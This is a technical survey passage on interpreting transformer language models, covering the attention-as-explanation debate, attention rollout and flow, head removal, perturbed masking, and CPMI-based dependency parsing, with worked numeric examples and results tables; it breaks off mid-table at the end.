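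Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, first checked whether the words with the most attention mattered most. They estimated each word's importance from the gradient (how fast the output changes with a small change to the word's input) and by deleting the word. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of 0.37 with the gradient estimates and about 0.3 with the deletion estimates. When they replaced the BiLSTM encoder with one that processes each word separately, the correlation with the gradient rose to about 0.65.

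Jain and Wallace then kept the hidden states fixed and changed the weights. Randomly shuffling the weights often made little difference to the prediction, even when one word had most of the attention. They also searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while moving the output by no more than 0.01, and the difference was often close to the maximum possible. In one negative review, the original attention was concentrated on *waste* and the alternative on *was*, with the same prediction. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for it. The main exception was a task of finding diabetes in hospital records, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention off them did change positive predictions.

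Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set an attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. In their main model, which attends over sentences, removing the largest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. But in 84% to 90% of cases across the four datasets, neither removal changed the decision. They next removed weights in order until the decision changed. Starting with the largest gradients often took fewer removals than starting with the largest weights. For every model whose hidden states mixed information between words, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. In models without that mixing, the attention order did about as well as the gradient order, or better.

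Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the weak correlations but dispute the evidence from rearranged weights. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, without requiring that any trained model could produce them. A film review averages 179 words, which leaves a great deal of freedom to find a weighted average that gives the same yes-or-no answer.

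Their first test was to force all the weights to be equal. This lowered F1 by less than one point on two news datasets, so those tasks can't settle whether attention explains a model's predictions: "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They also retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much the weights vary without deliberate rearrangement. The weights varied a lot for records without diabetes, so the rearranged weights for those records are weaker evidence against attention as an explanation.

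Another test reused the weights in a simpler classifier that looks at each word in isolation. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help this classifier too. The last row of the F1 results uses weights from an adversary, a single model trained to match the original model's predictions while making its attention as different as possible from the original's.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
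|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on every dataset, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights are much less useful, except on the anaemia dataset. Wiegreffe and Pinter could still train adversarial models that matched the original's accuracy with substantially different attention, though the difference was smaller than Jain and Wallace's search had suggested. They conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, or a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its prediction. Their results suggest that explanations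 based on attention may be plausible, but caution against assuming they are faithful.

None of these numbers applies directly to a transformer. The classifiers had one attention layer just before the output, and rearranging its weights has no obvious equivalent in a model with hundreds of heads. Serrano and Smith say that self-attention and multiple heads might behave differently. But the likely cause of the weak correlations is also present in transformers. A hidden state that contains information from the whole text is a poor stand-in for the word at its position, and in a transformer this is true from the second layer on. The distinction between plausible and faithful also applies. A head that matches a treebank is plausible by construction, but the match doesn't show whether the model uses the head.

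The argument has continued for transformers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) found no definitive theoretical support for either side. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal case against attention is mistaken and that the part of the attention matrix that affects the output, once isolated, has a causal role. Their argument applies to this corrected matrix, so the raw weights could still be misleading.

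### Tracing attention back to the input

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, offer two corrections for mixing. Both trace attention down through the layers to the original words. They average the heads in each layer to get one matrix W, then allow for the residual connection by mixing it equally with the identity matrix I:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the bottom layer up. If R(l) is the rollout at layer l, then R(1) = A(1) and R(l) = A(l) R(l − 1). This amounts to multiplying the weights along each path from a token down to an input word, then adding up the products.

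In an example with two tokens and two layers, token 1 in layer 2 gives 0.2 of its attention to itself and 0.8 to token 2. The residual correction changes these weights to 0.6 and 0.4. If the corrected layer 1 has rows (0.7, 0.3) for token 1 and (0.4, 0.6) for token 2, the share of word 2 in token 1 after both layers is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42. The raw weight of 0.8 is almost twice that, partly because token 2 was already 40% word 1 after layer 1.

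Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the most that could flow from the token to each word. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, word 2 gets 0.3 through one path and 0.4 through the other, for a total of 0.7, and word 1 gets 1.0. The totals don't have to add up to 1, because the method calculates each one separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For each input word, they replaced it with an unknown-word token and measured the change in the probability of the right answer. They then correlated these changes with the attention scores, over 2,000 sentences:

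| Score | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Raw attention weights are almost useless as a measure of influence after the first layer, and both rollout and flow correct this. However, raw attention in layer 1, before any mixing, does about as well as rollout in layer 6. The gains also nearly disappeared on a sentiment task with DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, where the last-layer correlations with the gradient were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

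Rollout is poorly suited to current chatbots. Abnar and Zuidema warn that in causal models both rollout and attention flow favour early tokens and need rescaling. Sinks make this much worse, because rollout ignores value vectors and counts attention to a sink as information. If each layer gives 0.8 of its attention to the first token, the residual correction halves that to 0.4, leaving 0.6 for the other tokens. After ten layers, rollout assigns the other tokens 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and the first token gets the rest. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on a generative model and got a mean average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset, against 73.7 for its own method, which suppresses attention to chosen tokens and records the change in output. It rejected attention flow as too slow for large models. Recent users of rollout claim less for it. *Interior interpretability with attention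 rollout* (2026) specifies that "influence" means only what the rollout matrix encodes, which may differ from what happens to the hidden states.

### Removing heads

A more direct test of a head's influence is to set its output to zero for every token, leave the rest of the model unchanged, and compare the model's loss or accuracy before and after. Because this test runs the full model, it takes account of value vectors, the residual connection and all the later layers.

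Kobayashi and colleagues cite two 2019 studies in which pruning some of a transformer's heads left its performance unchanged or even improved it. In work on current models, Sun and colleagues describe heads dominated by sink tokens as redundant, citing two 2026 studies, one of which calls them "dormant" heads and the other "garbage" heads. The value-vector account predicts this redundancy. A head that puts nearly all its weight on a token with a tiny value vector adds almost nothing, so removing it should do little harm, and its largest attention weights mark its least influential links.

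Removing heads that track word relations clearly damages some models but not others, as in the pronoun experiments described earlier. A relevant head may seem unimportant if another head carries the same information. Removing either one alone then changes nothing, and only removing both shows that the model needs the information.

The test can also exaggerate a head's influence. Later layers were never trained on input from a model with a missing head, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost information. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights for this reason, because removing weights would otherwise shrink the average in a way the classifier had not seen in training. Such effects can be large. In Barbero and colleagues' experiment, removing the beginning marker nearly tripled the loss in models that had always seen it first, but models trained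 without a fixed marker did about equally well with or without one (losses of 2.69 and 2.70).

Removing a head is also a broader test than probing. If BERT got worse without the direct-object head 8-10, the cause might be the loss of the head's links between verbs and objects or of anything else the head does. Setting one attention weight in that head to zero would isolate one link, but the same two words can also influence each other through other heads and through intermediate words. Changing the input word itself, as Abnar and Zuidema did to check their attention scores, affects all of these routes at once.

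## How perturbed masking builds an impact matrix

Perturbed masking, a method from Wu and colleagues, changes the input instead of reading attention weights. It masks one word of a sentence in BERT's input, then also masks a second word and measures how much this changes BERT's representation at the first word's position. Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table called an impact matrix.

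### From two masked sentences to one score

To find the impact of *flew* on *kite* in the sentence *She flew the kite*, writing □ for the mask symbol:

1. Mask *kite*, run BERT on *She flew the □*, and record the final hidden state at the position of *kite*.
2. Mask *flew* as well, run BERT on *She □ the □*, and record the state at the same position.
3. Measure the difference between the two states.

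In general, the impact of word j on word i is

f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = d(H(x \ {xᵢ})ᵢ, H(x \ {xᵢ, xⱼ})ᵢ)

Here x is the sentence, the backslash means "with these words masked", H(…)ᵢ is the hidden state at position i, and d is a measure of difference. Wu and colleagues tried two measures. Dist is the Euclidean distance between the two hidden states, and Prob is the drop in the probability that BERT gives to the true word at position i.

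The numbers below are invented, with two numbers per state instead of BERT-base's 768. Every state is the one at the position of *kite*.

| Input | State | Dist | Probability of *kite* | Prob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She flew the □ | (2, 5) | | 0.20 | |
| She □ the □ | (5, 1) | 5.0 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| She flew □ □ | (2, 3) | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| □ flew the □ | (2.6, 5.8) | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The two measures agree here, but they can differ because Prob measures only the change in the true word's probability. If masking the second word moves probability from *plane* to *flag* and leaves *kite* at 0.20, Prob is zero while Dist is not. Prob can also be negative, when masking the second word makes the true word more likely.

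A bigger problem with Prob is that many words are hard to predict. If *kite* started with a probability of only 0.001, no context word could get a positive Prob score above 0.001, however informative it was. A log ratio of the two probabilities avoids this, and is the basis of a later measure called CPMI. The problem with Prob may partly explain why Dist gave Wu and colleagues trees closer to human annotation. They made Dist their default, and most later users of the method have done the same.

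The Dist scores fill one row of the matrix. Each row belongs to the word that BERT is predicting, and each column to the word that the researcher masks second:

| | She | flew | the | kite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0 | … | … | … |
| flew | … | 0 | … | 6.5 |
| the | … | … | 0 | … |
| kite | 1.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero because masking a word that is already masked changes nothing. The matrix is not symmetric, since *flew* has an impact of 5.0 on *kite*, but *kite* has an impact of 6.5 on *flew*. Both scores use the input *She □ the □*, but at different positions and in comparison with different single-mask inputs, so they need not be equal. The difference makes sense here because few verbs go as naturally with *kite* as *flew* does, whereas someone can fly many things.

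When BERT splits a word into pieces, Wu and colleagues mask all of them together, because BERT could infer the rest from one visible piece. They average the impact on a split word over its pieces. For its impact on other words, they use the value for its first piece, assuming that all its pieces have the same impact. They tried alternatives to the averaging and found no significant difference.

Wu and colleagues plot impact matrices as heatmaps, with darker cells for greater impact. In a sentence ending in *this will be a little different*, the column for *different* has a dark stripe covering the words just before it. This matches the reference tree, in which *different* governs the rest of that phrase. In *social media transitions on Capitol Hill*, from the same sentence, *media* and *on* are both next to *transitions*, but the impact between *media* and *transitions* is much greater than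 between *on* and *transitions*, so distance alone doesn't explain the pattern.

### How many inputs it takes

The two scores for a pair of words use the same double-masked input, so a sentence of T words needs T inputs with one mask and T(T − 1)/2 with two, or T(T + 1)/2 in total. *She flew the kite* needs 10 inputs, a 20-word sentence needs 210, and a 40-word sentence needs 820. An attention table needs one run of the model for a sentence of any length.

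Perturbed masking is practical for BERT. The English treebank that Wu and colleagues used has 1,000 sentences averaging about 21 words, so the method takes more than 200,000 short runs of the model. Doing the same with a model thousands of times larger would require a great deal of compute.

Some uses need only part of the matrix. In *Effective Unsupervised Constrained Text Generation based on Perturbed Masking*, Fu, Ou and colleagues (2022) improve a draft sentence by repeatedly editing the word that seems to fit worst, which they take to be the one with the least impact on its two neighbours. This requires masking only single words and adjacent pairs, so a 20-word sentence needs about 40 inputs.

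### Why the method masks, and why it masks twice

Word i is masked first so that BERT can't copy it. If *kite* were visible, the state at its position would already contain the word, and hiding *flew* would change only what the context adds. With *kite* hidden, BERT has to build the state from the other words, so the change reflects how much *flew* contributes to predicting *kite*. Wu and colleagues contrast this with two 2019 methods that perturb the sentence only once.

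A researcher could also remove the second word by deleting it or replacing it with a random word, but either would change more than necessary. Deleting *flew* gives *She the □*, which shifts the later words one place to the left and leaves no sign that a verb is missing. A random replacement adds new information. In *She ate the □*, *ate* suggests food, so the change at *kite* would combine the effects of removing *flew* and adding *ate*.

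Replacing a word with the mask symbol keeps the other words in place and marks the missing word as unknown. The symbol was also common in BERT's training, where it replaced about 12% of all tokens. Two masks come close to that rate in a 20-word sentence, but they hide half the words in a four-word sentence.

The method reads the state from BERT's last layer, which BERT uses to predict words. An attention table describes an intermediate step whose contribution later layers may discard, whereas a change in the last layer's state remains after every layer has run. However, the matrix can't show which layer or head connected the two words.

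### Masking whole spans

The method also works on spans, such as phrases, clauses or paragraphs. The researcher masks every token in span i and averages the states at those positions, then masks span j as well and averages the states at the same positions again. The impact is the Euclidean distance between the two averages. A text of ten clauses needs 55 inputs, whatever their length.

Wu and colleagues applied this version to a collection of scientific abstracts in which annotators had linked each clause-like unit to the one it depends on. Trees built from the span matrices attached about 34% of units correctly, compared with 6.3% for a BERT with random weights and 41.5% for attaching every unit to the previous one. The span matrices therefore contain some information about document structure, but the trees are less accurate than a rule that relies only on main clauses usually coming before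 their subordinate clauses in these abstracts.

Masking a long span also removes much more text than masking a word. When two 15-token clauses are masked, BERT has to fill 30 gaps, and averaging over 15 positions can hide a large change at one of them.

### Where the scores mislead

A Euclidean distance of 5 has no meaning by itself. If a second model had final states twice as long as BERT's and output weights half as large, it would make the same predictions, but every impact would double. Scores from different models are therefore not comparable. Even within one matrix, only scores in the same row are measured from the same starting state, so the 6.5 and 5.0 above don't establish that *kite* influences *flew* more than the reverse. The distance also includes changes to the state that don't affect the prediction.

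The lack of a unit matters when a method turns distances into probabilities. Fu and colleagues subtract each word's average impact on its neighbours from 1, then apply a softmax to get the probability of editing each word. If all the distances doubled, the words would keep the same ranking, but the softmax would concentrate more of the probability on the worst-fitting word.

In *What does Parameter-free Probing Really Uncover?*, Buder-Gröndahl (2024) repeated the experiment with the same formula and found that the root of the sentence, usually the main verb, has a high impact on nearly every other word. Wrong attachments to the root made up 35% of all disagreements between BERT's trees and the annotated ones, and many of them crossed clause boundaries. In *that's not what we need*, for example, *we* should attach to *need*, but BERT's tree attaches it to the root. Buder-Gröndahl suggests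 that the main verb constrains both the grammar and the likely meanings of many other words, which makes it useful for predicting them. One word may therefore have a large impact on another because it is informative in general, even if the two have no particular link.

Double masking also removes context that the two words share. Neither state in the formula comes from the complete sentence. A kite can be a toy or a bird, and in *She flew the kite* the verb shows that it is a toy. To measure the impact of *kite* on *flew*, the researcher has to mask *flew*, which leaves *kite* ambiguous. The score then measures an ambiguous word's influence on a masked position, which may differ from how the two words interact in BERT when neither is masked.

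The mask symbol may have effects of its own. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that extra masks degrade the performance of LLaDA, a newer model that also learns by filling in masked text, and that further training reduces the problem. If BERT has a similar weakness, part of each impact comes from adding a mask, whichever word it covers.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. In *The two dogs were asleep*, both *two* and *dogs* indicate that the verb is plural. Suppose that BERT gives *were* these probabilities:

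| Masked along with *were* | Probability of *were* | Prob |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.90 | |
| *two* | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| *dogs* | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| *two* and *dogs* | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Each word seems to have almost no impact because the other one still supplies the information, but together they account for most of BERT's confidence. A pairwise matrix never includes the last row, so a low score doesn't prove that a word is irrelevant. The opposite error occurs when a prediction needs two words at once. Masking either one destroys the prediction, so each word gets the full impact. For both reasons, the sum of the scores in a row doesn't measure the combined influence of the context.

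Testing groups of words would reveal redundancy, but a 20-word sentence has 1,140 groups of three, and the number of groups rises steeply with their size.

### Adapting the method to newer models

Diffusion language models such as LLaDA still use masked prediction, starting from a row of masks and filling in several at each step. Which words they can safely fill in at the same time depends on how much the words influence each other. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measures this influence with a matrix very similar to the one from perturbed masking. Each entry is the expected change in the prediction at one masked position when the model reveals the word at another. Both methods compare an input that has two masks with one that has a single mask. Unlike in perturbed masking, the second word is still unknown, so the entry is an expectation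 over what it might be, and the scores run from 0 to 1.

*Parallel Sampling from Masked Diffusion Models via Conditional Independence Testing* (2025) saves computation by testing sets of positions at once. The number of runs grows only with the logarithm of the number of masked positions, but the method produces a set of independent positions rather than a score for every pair. It assumes that if a set of positions doesn't influence a prediction, no subset does. This assumption fails when the effects of different words cancel out, though it still holds when words are redundant.

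With a causal model, the researcher doesn't need to mask word i, because the model predicts each word before reading it. The researcher runs the model once on the full sentence and once with each word removed, then compares the predictions at all later positions. For 20 words, this takes about 21 runs instead of 210. But, as with attention, only half the table is filled, since *flew* can have an impact on *kite* but not the reverse.

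*Perturbation* (2026) has the same limitation, although despite its name it describes a different method, which trains a model on a single example. The method can't reliably study word senses in causal models, because the words that determine a word's sense often come after it. The paper suggests trying something like echo embeddings, which feed in the text twice so that the second copy can draw on all of the first. To build an impact matrix this way, the researcher would have to hide word i in the first copy to stop the model from copying it, and the number of forward passes would again grow quadratically with the length of the text.

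Causal models usually have no mask symbol, so it is also unclear how best to remove word j. Deleting it shifts the later words. Blocking later words from attending to j keeps them in place but fails when j comes immediately before i. A causal model predicts each word from the state at the previous position, so in this case it predicts i from j's own state, which the blocking doesn't alter. Word j would then appear to have no impact on the next word. This would be a serious gap, because about half of the grammatical links in English newspaper text join neighbouring words.

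Two recent adaptations largely avoid this problem by using whole sentences as their units. Both study the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes while working towards an answer. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measures how the predictions for each later sentence change. It computes the KL divergence at each token, which compares two probability distributions over the whole vocabulary and is zero if they are identical, then averages the logarithm of these values over the later sentence.

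Bogdan and colleagues tested this on 20 solutions to mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model, with an average of 144 sentences each. As a check, they had the model rewrite its solution many times from a given sentence onwards, to see whether replacing that sentence made a later one less likely to appear. The rank correlation between the two matrices was 0.20 on average, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. They consider this substantial, since rewriting is noisy and also captures indirect effects. Still, it is weak support for any individual link. They acknowledge that blocking attention gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input, and that the redundancy problem remains, because a later sentence may have several independent causes, each sufficient by itself.

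In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) delete one sentence at a time and measure the change in the average log probability of the tokens in each later sentence. If that average falls from −0.40 to −0.65, the deleted sentence gets a score of 0.25. Their method, AttriCoT, fits a linear model to these changes, but with single deletions and no penalty on large coefficients, this is equivalent to subtracting the new average from the original.

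To evaluate the scores, Wei and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked earlier sentences together and measured how far the log probability fell. AttriCoT caused a larger fall than the *Thought Anchors* scores in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On one set of school mathematics problems, its lead over the better version of *Thought Anchors* ranged from 3% to 19%. But the test favours AttriCoT, because both use the same intervention and measure of change. Wei and colleagues also tried to reduce computation by setting attention weights to zero in a single layer, but this scored only about a third to a half as much as AttriCoT.

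Adding an equal number of random pair deletions improved AttriCoT's results only slightly. Redundancy may still be common, because random pairs will seldom include two sentences with the same information, and a linear model has no term for how their effects combine.

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, compared the *Thought Anchors* scores with annotated links between reasoning steps, such as the link from a premise to its conclusion. Another language model produced most of these annotations, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. On competition mathematics problems solved by the model QwQ-32B, the scores predicted the links better than chance, but not significantly better than choosing the nearest earlier steps.

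## What an impact score means in terms of probability

Changes in probability are easier to interpret than distances between hidden states. Where Wu and colleagues' Prob measure subtracts one probability from another, Hoover and colleagues divide them and take the logarithm, which gives contextualized pointwise mutual information (CPMI):

CPMI(wᵢ; wⱼ) = log [ p(wᵢ | W₋ᵢ) / p(wᵢ | W₋ᵢ,ⱼ) ]

Here W₋ᵢ is the sentence with only word i masked, and W₋ᵢ,ⱼ is the sentence with words i and j masked. Perturbed masking already uses both of these inputs, so CPMI takes no extra runs. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and each bit means that seeing word j doubles the probability of word i. The numbers below are invented:

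| p(word i), word j visible | p(word i), word j masked | Difference (Prob) | CPMI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −2 |

In the first two rows, word j makes word i four times as likely, so CPMI is the same in both, but Prob differs by a factor of ten. Both scores can be negative, as in the last row.

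If BERT splits word i into pieces, Hoover and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the pieces, each given the ones before it. Because the score uses a logarithm, a fall in probability from 0.000004 to 0.000001 also counts as 2 bits, although a model's estimates of such tiny probabilities are probably less reliable.

### Two directions that should agree

In theory, CPMI is symmetric. *Discovery of Linguistic Relations Using Lexical Attraction* (Yuret, 1998) gives an example from an early parser that used ordinary mutual information, without sentence context. In news text, *Northern* has a probability of about 2^−12.6, but this rises to 36% before *Ireland*, a gain of 11.12 bits. In the other direction, the probability of *Ireland* rises from 2^−14.65 to about 9% after *Northern*, also a gain of 11.12 bits. The gains must match because both equal log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))], which is the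 same whichever word is given.

The same would be true of BERT if all its predictions came from a single joint distribution, meaning one set of probabilities for whole sentences. Young, Chen and You (2023), in *Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models*, use a counting argument to show why they need not. A language with two words, in which every sentence is two words long, has four possible sentences. Their probabilities add up to 1, so three numbers determine the joint distribution. A masked model makes four separate predictions: the first word given each possible second word, and the second word given each possible first word. Training doesn't force these four to be compatible. A causal model needs only three numbers, one for the first word and two for the second, so its predictions can't be inconsistent in this way. For sentences of L words and a vocabulary of V, a masked model has L(V^L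 − V^(L−1)) free predictions even with only one word masked at a time, roughly L times as many as the joint distribution needs.

These contradictions are large in practice. Young and colleagues tested RoBERTa-base on two-word phrases in context, such as *Brown cats*, and alternatives such as *Brown dogs*, *White cats* and *White dogs*. The four phrases involve eight conditional probabilities, and in a consistent model any seven of them determine the eighth. RoBERTa-base's prediction for the eighth differed from the value calculated from the other seven by an average factor of about 2.3, or 1.2 bits.

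*CONTESTS* (Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend, 2024) calculated the joint probability of two neighbouring words twice, predicting a different word first each time. The difference between the two log probabilities equals the difference between CPMI in the two directions. In seven masked models, the median difference was close to zero, so neither direction scores much higher overall. But the differences varied widely, and the two scores for a particular pair can be far apart. Larger masked models were more consistent.

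Part of the inconsistency is prediction error. In *Deriving Language Models from Masked Language Models*, Torroba Hennigen and Kim (2023) computed the joint distribution over two masked words that came closest to BERT's predictions. This distribution predicted single words better than BERT-base did on one of two datasets and slightly worse on the other. On the first dataset, its perplexity for randomly chosen pairs was 10.8, against 11.2 for BERT-base.

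Newer masked models have the same problem. *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?* (Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues, 2026) estimated the dependence within groups of masked tokens in four diffusion language models. The estimates generally ranked the groups much as an exact calculation did, except for Dream-instruct, mainly on prose, where that model's predictions were least consistent with each other.

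The asymmetry makes little difference to the trees. Hoover and colleagues summed the scores in both directions to get one score per pair, and got very similar results using only one direction.

### Why masked training might find grammar

A high CPMI means that one word helps to predict another, but the two words aren't necessarily grammatically related. In *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling*, Zhang and Hashimoto (2021) give a theoretical reason to expect some connection between CPMI and grammar.

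Their argument uses graphical models, which represent variables as points and join two points with a line if the variables depend on each other directly. If rain makes streets wet and wet streets make cars skid, then rain and skidding are correlated, but rain doesn't help predict skids for someone who already knows whether the street is wet. The graph therefore joins rain to wet streets and wet streets to skids, but not rain to skids. A classic algorithm finds these lines by predicting each variable from all the others and keeping the predictors with nonzero coefficients. Masked training also predicts each token from all the others, and Zhang and Hashimoto describe it as a nonlinear extension of this algorithm.

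The corresponding measure of direct dependence is conditional mutual information, I(xᵢ; xⱼ | rest), which is the average CPMI over all pairs of words that could occupy positions i and j, weighted by their probability. It is zero if no line joins the two positions, because neither word helps to predict the other once the rest of the sentence is known.

Hidden variables complicate this. *Referee* and *penalty* are both common in text about football, so they can seem dependent even if they have no direct link. Zhang and Hashimoto represent the topic as a hidden variable Z and prove that

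I(xᵢ; xⱼ | rest) − I(xᵢ; xⱼ | Z, rest) ≤ 2H(Z | rest)

H(Z | rest) is the entropy of the topic given the other words, which measures how uncertain the topic remains after reading them. If they make one of two topics 99% likely, the entropy is 0.08 bits, and the topic can add at most 0.16 bits to the score. If both topics are still equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit and the limit is 2 bits, enough to outweigh many real links. (The same algebra gives a tighter limit of H(Z | rest), without the factor of 2.) Short sentences are the hardest case because they contain fewer clues to the topic.

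Zhang and Hashimoto also prove that the error in a model's estimate of conditional mutual information is no larger than the average KL divergence between the true distribution of words and the model's predictions. Masked training reduces this divergence, so a model that predicts masked words better should give more accurate estimates.

The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Apart from the hidden topic, each word depends directly on only a few others.
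- Training masks one token at a time, whereas BERT's training masks many.
- The text has a single joint distribution, and the model's predictions come close to it. As the consistency tests show, BERT's predictions don't fit any single distribution exactly.
- For a further result, that masked prediction implicitly recovers the hidden topic, the variables are Gaussian and the predictor is linear. Neither is true of words and BERT.

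The mathematics does not imply that direct statistical dependencies are grammatical ones. Zhang and Hashimoto treat that correspondence as a hypothesis and test it by parsing.

Some methods for speeding up diffusion language models use the same picture. *DAPD* (2026) treats the masked tokens as a graphical model and fills in several at once if no line joins any two of them. Such tokens can still depend on each other through indirect paths, but *DAPD* treats this dependence as negligible in natural language.

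### Averaging over the words that could have been there

To calculate conditional mutual information exactly, one would need the true probability of every pair of words in the two positions. Zhang and Hashimoto approximate it by sampling from BERT:

1. Mask words i and j.
2. Draw a word for position i from BERT's prediction and insert it.
3. Draw a word for position j, given the new word at i, and insert that.
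4. Redraw the two words in turn, for 2,000 steps in all.
5. Use the sampled pairs to calculate the average log p(xᵢ | xⱼ, rest), and subtract the average log probability of xᵢ when xⱼ is unknown.

A ten-word sentence has 45 pairs, so this takes about 90,000 sampling steps. The method also assumes that BERT's samples resemble real text. *Neural Estimation of Pairwise Mutual Information in Masked Discrete Sequence Models* (Wang, Sharma and Li, 2026) avoids most of this computation by training a small network to predict the whole table from a model's hidden states in one run. The predicted tables recover the known constraints of Sudoku puzzles. The network learns from the model's own probabilities and needs no human annotation, but it has trained parameters.

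Averaging can change the score a good deal. Suppose that in *She □ the □* the only possible verbs are *flew* and *read*, the only possible nouns are *kite* and *book*, and the pairs have these probabilities:

| | kite | book |
|---|---|---|
| flew | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| read | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Each word has a probability of 0.5 by itself. In *She flew the kite*, the CPMI between verb and noun is log₂(0.45 / 0.25), or 0.85 bits. In *She read the kite*, it is log₂(0.05 / 0.25), or −2.3 bits, so a tree built from the highest scores would probably leave the verb and its object unconnected. Conditional mutual information is 0.53 bits in both sentences because it measures how much the two positions constrain each other, whichever words fill them.

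Zhang and Hashimoto tested this on the 389 *Wall Street Journal* test sentences of ten words or fewer, with Stanford Dependencies as the reference. They repeated the test on 200 sentences averaging 24.1 words. For each sentence, they took the tree with the highest total score from BERT-base. The numbers are UUAS in percent:

| Method | Up to ten words | Longer sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random tree | 28.50 | 9.14 |
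| Mutual information without context | 33.94 | 28.05 |
| Conditional PMI (their name for CPMI) | 52.44 | 44.75 |
| Linking neighbours | 54.13 | 47.69 |
| Klein and Manning's parser | 55.91 | 48.76 |
| Conditional mutual information | 58.74 | 50.62 |

Klein and Manning's well-known 2004 parser learns grammar from sentences without parse trees, though it needs the correct part of speech for each word. Zhang and Hashimoto trained a public implementation of it themselves. According to Hoover and colleagues, Klein and Manning originally reported 63.7% on the full collection of *Wall Street Journal* sentences of this length. The test sets differ, but the gap is large enough to make BERT's win over the parser doubtful.

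The lead over linking neighbouring words is firmer, at 4.6 points on short sentences and 2.9 on longer ones, and it is larger for some relations. On 5,000 other sentences, conditional mutual information linked 59% of direct objects to their verbs, compared with 30% for linking neighbours. For coordinated words (as in *apathy or anger*), the figures were 43% and 8%. Conditional mutual information did worse on relations that nearly always join neighbours, such as the parts of a compound number, where it scored 51% against 93%.

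### CPMI across models and languages

Hoover and colleagues tested CPMI on 1,700 *Wall Street Journal* sentences of all lengths, also with Stanford Dependencies. They used Eisner's algorithm, which finds the highest-scoring tree whose links don't cross. The last two columns show how many of the reference links each method found:

| Source of the scores | UUAS | Links between neighbours | Longer links |
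|---|---|---|---|
| Random table | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Linking neighbours | 0.49 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Word2Vec | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| DistilBERT | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| BERT-large | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.13 |
| BERT-base | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.21 |
| XLNet-base | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| XLM | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| XLNet-large | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| BART-large | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Word2Vec, an older system that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, provides a measure of mutual information that ignores context. All but one of the transformers do better than Word2Vec, but none does better than linking adjacent words.

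BERT-large has one of the best totals but is barely better than chance on longer links. XLNet-base finds almost twice as many of these links, despite a lower total. Hoover and colleagues suggest that this comes from XLNet's training, in which it predicts words in random orders, often without seeing their neighbours. Any two models share only 25% to 48% of their links.

CPMI is clearly better than linking neighbours for a few relations. With XLNet-base, CPMI finds 47% of direct objects, while linking neighbours finds 21%. But for links between non-adjacent words, no model finds more than half of the links in any relation.

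Hoover and colleagues also used multilingual BERT on the same 1,000 sentences in 20 languages. CPMI scored between 0.34 (Japanese) and 0.52 (Polish). It scored higher than linking neighbouring words in six languages (English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish), but never by more than 0.04. It tied in Czech and Russian and scored lower in the other twelve, by as much as 0.14 in Japanese and Thai. The six languages where it scored higher are all western European, so results from English alone would make CPMI look better than it is.

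### Why the two papers' scores differ

Zhang and Hashimoto's 58.74 and Hoover and colleagues' 0.46 for BERT-base look far apart, but much of the gap comes from sentence length. Hoover and colleagues also report scores for the same 389 short sentences, and for trees whose links may cross, as Zhang and Hashimoto's may. Here are those scores for BERT-base, in percent:

| | Up to ten words | Longer or all lengths |
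|---|---|---|
| Linking neighbours, Hoover and colleagues | 53 | 49 |
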